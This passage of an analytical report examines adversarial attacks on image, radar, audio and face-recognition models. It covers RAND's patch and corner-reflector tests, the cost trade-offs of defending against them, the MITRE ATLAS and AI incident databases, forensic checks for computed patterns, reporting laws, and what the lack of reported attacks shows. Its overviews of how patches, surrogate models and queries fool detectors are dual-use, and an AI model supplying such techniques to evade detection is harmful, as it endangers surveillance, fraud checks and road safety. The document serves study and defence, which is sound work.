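RAND's researchers also compared computed attacks with simpler methods. They imagined an American force using cameras, radar and intercepted radio messages to search for a valuable enemy vehicle. They asked whether the enemy could hide the vehicle by fooling the software, but didn't study decoys.

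For the camera test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They had computed the patches with full knowledge of the three detectors they used. When they added the patches to the images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. Printed patches were much less effective. At around 100 feet, they could make a detector split the Jeep into two objects or draw its box in the wrong place. From higher up, the camera couldn't resolve the pattern and the patches stopped working. The researchers estimated that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field.

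They also calculated that a patch that worked on 99% of frames would still let the software find a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds. A rate of 30 frames a second gives that figure. As with the Peugeot, failures may come in clusters, so the actual gaps between detections could be longer.

The test is less informative about a small attack drone, which flies much closer to its target than a surveillance aircraft does. Zhang and colleagues also thought it wasn't feasible to build such a pattern into a moving vehicle's camouflage. Di and colleagues have since wrapped a whole car in one, but it raised the miss rate only modestly.

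The simulated radar test favours simple methods more clearly. A corner reflector is a cheap metal object that bounces radar straight back and appears as a bright spot. Placing one on each vehicle lowered the detector's score for finding and naming vehicles from 57% to 32%. Scattering reflectors at random had no effect. When the researchers used a computer to search for the best places to put three reflectors, it clustered them near one vehicle, as most soldiers would have guessed. Retraining the detector on pictures with reflectors brought its score back to 56%.

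In the audio test, software had to recognise 100 Mandarin speakers. It identified the speaker 82% of the time in clean recordings and 70% of the time after a well-known computed attack. Adding static lowered the figure to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate, which discards some of the sound, lowered it to 32%. The comparison is unfair to the computed attack, because its designers built it to make software transcribe the wrong words, which it does extremely well. The computed attack was also much harder to detect with a statistical check that separated the crudely altered recordings from clean ones.

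Zhang and colleagues concluded that computed attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective. The radar and camera tests support this conclusion for long-range surveillance. An attacker who needs the deception to go unnoticed would have a better reason to use a computed attack.

### When an attack is worth defending against

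Raff and colleagues apply the economic argument to defenders. Companies can train a model to resist adversarial examples, but the training costs more and the model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. They argue that most companies should accept the risk or reduce it in other ways, for instance by limiting who can query the model.

They set out the trade-off in a formula. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model resistant. The ordinary model fails on every attack, while the resistant model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If every mistake costs the same and training costs nothing extra, the resistant model breaks even when

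z = A × p.

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, a defense that lowers its accuracy by more than 0.95 percentage points harms the company more than the attacks would.

Mistakes rarely cost the same, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, their formula gives

z = k × p × A ÷ (1 − p + k × p).

With k at 100 and the other numbers unchanged, the resistant model could lose nearly 48 percentage points and still break even. If only one input in a million is an attack, however, the break-even loss is less than 0.01 points. This loss depends almost entirely on how common and how harmful attacks are, and the authors used their own judgment to estimate the likelihood of each kind of attack. Their paper is therefore a good guide to what follows if attacks are rare, but it is weak evidence that attacks are in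 fact rare.

To check their reasoning, they examined eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks, most of them from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. Several were research demonstrations or flaws that someone had reported to the affected company. Criminals stole money from a victim in only one case, the Shanghai tax fraud, where they used injected video, which was cheaper than making adversarial examples.

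Raff and colleagues name several exceptions. Governments face states with enormous resources, banks offer attackers large rewards, and a company that supplies models to many others can expose all its customers at once. Armies and many users of face recognition belong to these groups. Raff and colleagues also expect that if a company keeps improving its ordinary security, an adversarial attack will eventually become the easiest one left. Similarly, jamming stopped being the easier way to attack drones once they no longer depended on radio links.

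### Later studies and the falling cost of computation

Later papers have repeated the claim more often than they have tested it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites Apruzzese and colleagues' 2022 finding that they couldn't identify an attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same work for the statement that no concrete evidence exists of an intruder using gradients to evade detection. Both papers are about software that watches networks for intruders. They give technical reasons for doubting that such attacks are practical, including that outsiders can't easily query the software. But citing the 2022 finding doesn't add a new search for criminal cases, so these citations shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

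It is hard to tell whether computing has become cheap enough to change attackers' choices, because researchers seldom recorded costs, so there is no baseline for measuring a fall. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

Some of what an attack requires is already easy to obtain, as Weckert's $77 shirt and Swearingen's tens of millions of digital tests show. Computation is no longer much of an obstacle for a pattern that only has to fool a public model on a screen.

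The remaining expense is mostly skilled work: extracting the target's model, writing the search, printing the pattern, and testing it outdoors in changing light. Berlin considered engineering the expensive part, and the phishing contest suggests that automation can replace some expertise. AI agents that write and run code could reduce this labour further. They would help least with the printing and outdoor testing, where the computed patterns for the Jeep and the Peugeot lost most of their effect. None of the studies discussed here measured the saving. An experiment could do so by giving several teams the same camera to fool, letting only some use an AI agent, and comparing the hours and money each team spent.

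Even if tools made computed attacks much easier, those attacks might not become common, because the same tools also make simple attacks easier. An agent that can search for an adversarial pattern can also produce a thousand phishing pages with different logos, or a convincing face-swap video. A criminal's choice depends on how the two methods compare in effort and success rate. Computed attacks would become more attractive if defenders learned to stop the simple ones, for example by training detectors on blurred logos and striped trucks.

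A state might reach that point sooner than a criminal would, because it can spread the cost of a pattern over thousands of vehicles and may gain far more from each success than a spammer does from a post. A reviewer of the 2022 paper asked whether cost matters at all to such an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues replied that even states don't have unlimited resources. That is true, but a state can spend a great deal before it runs out, and none of the paper's case studies examined a state attacker.

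## Whether an attack would be noticed and reported

A state that computed a pattern to hide its trucks would keep quiet about it, and the army it fooled might too. This secrecy weakens the simplest argument that few or no adversarial attacks on cameras have happened, which is that nobody has reported one. That argument assumes that somebody would discover some of the attacks and publish some of the discoveries.

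How strongly the lack of reported attacks suggests that none have occurred depends on who compiles the record and how often victims would recognise an attack and talk about it.

### What the public databases hold

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI is the easiest to count, because every case study in it carries the label "incident" or "exercise". In July 2026 MITRE listed 68 case studies, of which 18 were incidents and 50 were exercises. Most concern chatbots, AI agents or malware filters. Eight describe a way past a model that judges images or faces:

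| Case | Label | What reached the model | Computed to cause an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax fraud | Incident | Animated photographs, injected | No |
| ID.me wig fraud | Incident | Selfies that matched forged licences | No |
| Phishing pages | Incident | Logos altered by hand | No |
| ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals | Incident | Deepfake selfie videos | No |
| Microsoft product for small devices | Exercise | A picture altered by automated search | Yes |
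| Commercial face-identification service | Exercise | A printed patch | Yes |
| Android apps | Exercise | A visual trigger for models the researchers had tampered with | No |
| Mobile identity check | Exercise | Face-swapped video, injected | No |

Half of the eight are demonstrations, including both of the computed attacks. A MITRE team carried out the attack on the face-identification service. The team queried the service for the list of people it could recognise, trained a surrogate model on public data, and used the same averaging that produced the turtle to compute a patch that would work from many viewpoints. MITRE now says the team placed the printed patch in the physical environment. In an older account, on the *Case Studies Page* of ATLAS's forerunner from 2020, the patch enters through the service's programming interface as part of the input stream. If that version is right, the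 patch may never have been put in front of a deployed camera.

A case that MITRE labels an "incident" is not necessarily a malicious attack with a known victim. MITRE applies the label to a security lapse at the face-recognition company Clearview AI, where the intruder was a researcher, and to ProKYC, where the entry describes what a buyer could do with the tool and names no victim. MITRE's dollar figures also need checking. It puts the ID.me fraud at $3.4 million or more, while press reports put it at $900,000. It also says the Shanghai pair collected $77 million, which is roughly the face value of their invoices.

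MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence that anyone has used it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the lowest grade is Feasible, for techniques that have worked in research. Next is Demonstrated, and then Realized, for techniques seen in actual attacks. In July 2026, all three ways of optimising an input (with full access, with queries, and through a surrogate) were graded Demonstrated, as was tampering with the physical scene that a sensor records. Only altering an input by hand was graded Realized. However, the general heading above these methods, "Craft Adversarial Data", is also marked Realized, so a reader who sees only the heading could wrongly conclude that all of them have been seen in actual attacks.

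These grades are good evidence that nobody had brought MITRE a convincing case, but weaker evidence that no case existed, because the cases come from contributors. The forerunner of ATLAS asked contributors only for attacks on commercial systems in production that they had permission to share, so a bank could keep an attack private by refusing permission. Contributors' interests have also shifted. ATLAS held 33 case studies in September 2025, and of the 35 added by the following July, only two concern getting past a face or image model. MITRE (2026) describes a change to monthly releases, so the totals will have grown since.

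The AI Incident Database has stricter rules about harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, actual or near harm, and adequate evidence, but they don't rule on whether the allegations are true.

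At first, the AI Incident Database left out hypothetical and academic results. Two years after its launch, a backlog of such reports had built up, and *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* proposed a second category, the "issue", for a risk that has not yet produced a harmful event. A paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack now counts as an issue.

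The database includes a report on the stop-sign stickers, IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017). A report in this database is only a source document, and this one describes researchers fooling a classifier they had trained themselves. Counting every search result for "adversarial" as an attack would wrongly include it.

Atherton and McGregor's rules also leave out some failed attacks. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a computed pattern fools a bank's face matcher but the bank's next automatic check stops the fraud, the event would usually not count as an incident. MITRE did accept a case of this kind, in which altered logos fooled one part of the phishing detector but other parts caught the pages. Failed attacks are the ones a company is most likely to have on file,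 so leaving them out means the record contains fewer attacks than it could.

The third collection comes from news articles. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service gathers more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The OECD accepts that this captures only a subset of what happens.

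The OECD's AI incident monitor is badly suited to attacks that take months to identify, because it collects articles for only about four days after an event. If a car ran a stop sign and crashed because of a sticker on the sign, the news would probably report an ordinary crash, with nothing to link it to AI. If an investigator blamed the sticker months later, the monitor would have to pick that up as a separate event. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would help.

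Of the three, only ATLAS provides a current count of attacks on perception. The AI Incident Database has a coding scheme for recording whether an event was a researchers' test in controlled conditions and whether the system was deployed or sold, but a full count would still require sorting the reports one by one. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the database by keyword and found no real case, but that search is four years old.

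### Telling a computed pattern from an ordinary error

Models make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. In the car-park test, YOLOv5 missed the bare Peugeot in almost 4% of the pictures. Nobody investigates a miss like that, so an attacker who causes one more has a good chance of going unnoticed.

To investigate properly, someone would need the frames the sensor recorded, the exact version of the model that processed them, and the sign, shirt or vehicle itself. The first steps are simple and need only the frames and the model. The investigator runs the frames through the model to see whether the error recurs, then digitally replaces the suspicious pattern with a plain surface and runs them again. If the error recurs with the original frames but disappears with the edited ones, the pattern caused it.

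Finding a sticker on a misread sign doesn't show that anybody computed its pattern. Suppose one ordinary sticker in 1,000 happens to make a car misread a sign, and a city has 10,000 stickers on its signs. Cars will misread ten signs with no attacker involved. If an attacker adds one computed sticker that works, an investigator who examines every misread sign will find eleven, only one of which was attacked.

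Someone with the model's weights could tell a random pattern that happens to work from one computed to fool the model. Suppose the toy detector with 10,000 pixels gives a truck a score of 1.0, and every pixel is then repainted black or white, each moving the score up or down by 0.005. To push the score below zero, the pixels that lower it must outnumber those that raise it by more than 200, so just over 5,100 of the 10,000 must lower it. A random pattern that happens to work will therefore have about 51% of its pixels set in the harmful direction, while a pattern computed from the weights would have all of them set that way.

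Dirt, printing and blur would reduce that agreement, but the evidence could survive a large reduction. With 10,000 independent pixels, a random pattern's agreement is rarely more than about a percentage point from 50%, so even 60% would be very hard to explain by chance. But if a distant, compressed frame preserves only 100 independent patches of the pattern, about one random pattern in 35 will reach 60%. The object itself is therefore valuable, because the investigator can photograph it close up.

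In a deep network the pixels don't act separately, but a similar check is possible. The investigator makes many small random changes to the pattern and measures how each one affects the model's error. If somebody optimised the pattern against this model, most changes should weaken it, whereas a pattern that works by accident should be easy to improve. This evidence would be weaker if the attacker had optimised the pattern against a surrogate model, and the investigator would then have to repeat the test on the public models the attacker was likely to have used.

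This method would catch a pattern made with gradients but would miss one found by a crude search. Someone who painted 50 random patterns, tried them all and kept the best would also end up with about 51%. The finished pattern would look like chance, and only notes, test footage or a record of queries could prove that someone had searched for it. MITRE warns that even the queries may be hard to detect, because an attacker can use very few of them or test on an offline copy of the model.

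Often the evidence needed to identify an attack won't exist. The *Case Studies Page* described machine-learning systems in production as having "little to no logging and alerting". MITRE now recommends recording both inputs and outputs. A log of outputs alone would be useless, because an entry such as "no vehicle, confidence 0.42" doesn't show what the camera saw. A camera that saves a picture only when it detects something, as Swearingen says Flock's does, saves no picture when an attack prevents detection. Privacy rules also push companies to delete face images they no longer need. Even if the images survive, the model changes with each update, so unless the maker archives old versions, an investigator may test the images on a model that classifies them correctly.

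Injected video is easier to investigate. Biometric Update describes checking stored frames for parts that were compressed twice, and comparing the phone's motion sensor data with the movement in the video. Neither check would expose glasses with a pattern computed to fool the matcher, because the camera actually recorded them. An investigator who looked only for tampering would find a genuine video and might well conclude that the matcher had made an ordinary mistake.

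### Who would keep quiet, and who must report

An army that discovers its drones can't detect a certain pattern has an obvious reason to say nothing until it has retrained them, and perhaps for longer. The army using the pattern also has a reason to keep quiet, because it wants the pattern to keep working. A bank that discloses an attack on it invites imitators and worries its customers. A vendor can fix the model in the next update without saying why, and its contracts may forbid customers to discuss security problems.

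People other than the victim have reasons to report an attack. Security companies win business by describing new attacks, and confirming the first adversarial example in a real crime would make any researcher well known. Police like to announce arrests. Soldiers post photographs of odd paintwork within days, as they did with the striped trucks. So if an outsider learned of an attack, somebody would probably publish it. But the frames and the model usually belong to the victim, so outsiders may not find out.

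Several laws oblige companies to report incidents, and some would reach an attack on a camera:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order for automated driving | A crash above a set severity, with the system on during the previous 30 seconds | The road-safety regulator, which publishes the data |
| UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity | Regular monitoring, reported at least yearly, including new attacks | The authority that approves the vehicle |
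| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | A major computer incident at a bank or other financial firm | The financial supervisor |
| US suspicious activity reports | Suspected fraud above a set amount | The Treasury |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited a flaw in a digital product | National and EU cybersecurity agencies |

Most of these reports never become public, and American banks are not allowed to disclose that they have filed a suspicious activity report. The crash data are public, but companies can ask the regulator to withhold the description of the crash, which is where a sticker would be mentioned. The regulator's order doesn't require a report when a car brakes for a false sign without hitting anything.

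The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering an adversarial example. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. This should include makers of surveillance cameras, but it is unclear whether a model's tendency to misread a pattern counts as a flaw under the Act. The Act does not cover ordinary cars or military equipment.

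The EU's AI Act imposes its own duty to report serious incidents, but that duty would not cover the main targets of attack. The Act exempts military systems, leaves cars largely to vehicle law, and doesn't class a one-to-one face check, such as a bank's, as high-risk biometrics. The EU has also moved to postpone the rules for high-risk systems beyond 2026.

All these reporting duties begin when the company learns of an incident. A bank that mistakes an adversarial example for an ordinary deepfake will report it as a deepfake, if it reports it at all.

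### How much the silence rules out

A little arithmetic shows what the lack of reports is worth. Let p be the chance that an attack becomes public, and becomes public as a computed attack. If there have been k attacks and each has the same chance independently, the probability that all of them stay hidden is

(1 − p)ᵏ.

When this falls below 5%, the silence counts as evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, against there having been that many attacks.

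| Chance p that an attack becomes public | Silence rules out more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 298 attacks |
| 5% | 58 attacks |
| 10% | 28 attacks |
| 20% | 13 attacks |
| 50% | 4 attacks |

For small p, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ p. A lack of reports is much stronger evidence against a wave of attacks than against a few. If p is 5%, five attacks would all go unreported 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so the lack of reports barely helps distinguish five attacks from none.

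Nobody has measured p, but it helps to break it into parts. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, then recognise a computed pattern, then publish. The chances multiply. The figures below are guesses, chosen to show where each kind of case would get stuck:

| Attack | Noticed | Recognised as computed | Published | p | Silence rules out more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker that causes a road crash | 90% | 30% | 70% | 19% | 14 |
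| Pattern used in a bank fraud | 80% | 10% | 30% | 2.4% | 123 |
| Pattern painted on army vehicles | 80% | 5% | 50% | 2% | 148 |

Attacks are most likely to be discovered on roads. Police, insurers and sometimes federal investigators examine crashes, the sticker may still be on the sign, and the car may have saved some video. For serious crashes, a p of 10% to 30% seems reasonable, so stickers are unlikely to have caused dozens of them. When a misreading causes no crash, the driver brakes and drives on, and p could easily be below 1%.

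A bank usually learns of a fraud when the victim complains about a loan in their name. It has little reason to ask how the false selfie worked, since everyone involved will accept that it was a deepfake. The chance that an adversarial attack would be noticed and reported as one therefore seems to be a few per cent, so dozens of cases could have occurred without any being reported. Many fraud prosecutions mention wigs, masks and face swaps, but they don't raise this estimate much, because police can recognise a wig more easily than an adversarial example.

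Attacks in the war in Ukraine are unusually easy to notice, and photographs of the striped trucks spread almost at once. But if a Russian laboratory had computed those stripes, outsiders would have seen the same photographs and still concluded that somebody had painted them by eye. To recognize the stripes as computed, they would need a captured document or the Hornet's model, which Ukraine and the manufacturer keep to themselves. The last row counts separate designs because an army may paint one pattern on a thousand trucks, and a single discovery would expose them all.

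The formula also assumes that each attack has its own independent chance of coming out, and in war this is plainly false. One secrecy policy may cover everything. If there is a chance q that such a policy hides every case, the probability of silence becomes

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ᵏ,

which never falls below q, however many attacks there are. With q at 20%, silence alone can't reach the 95% level even against thousands of attacks. For armies, then, the argument from silence is close to worthless, while for serious road crashes it has some force.

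The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence about recent attacks, because cases take years to surface. The ID.me fraud began in October 2020, and MITRE added it to its catalogue three years later. MITRE dates the phishing case to December 2022 and added it in September 2025. At that pace, a computed attack from the summer of 2026 would appear in the catalogue in 2029. Attacks can also take years to go from demonstration to routine use, as GPS spoofing did.
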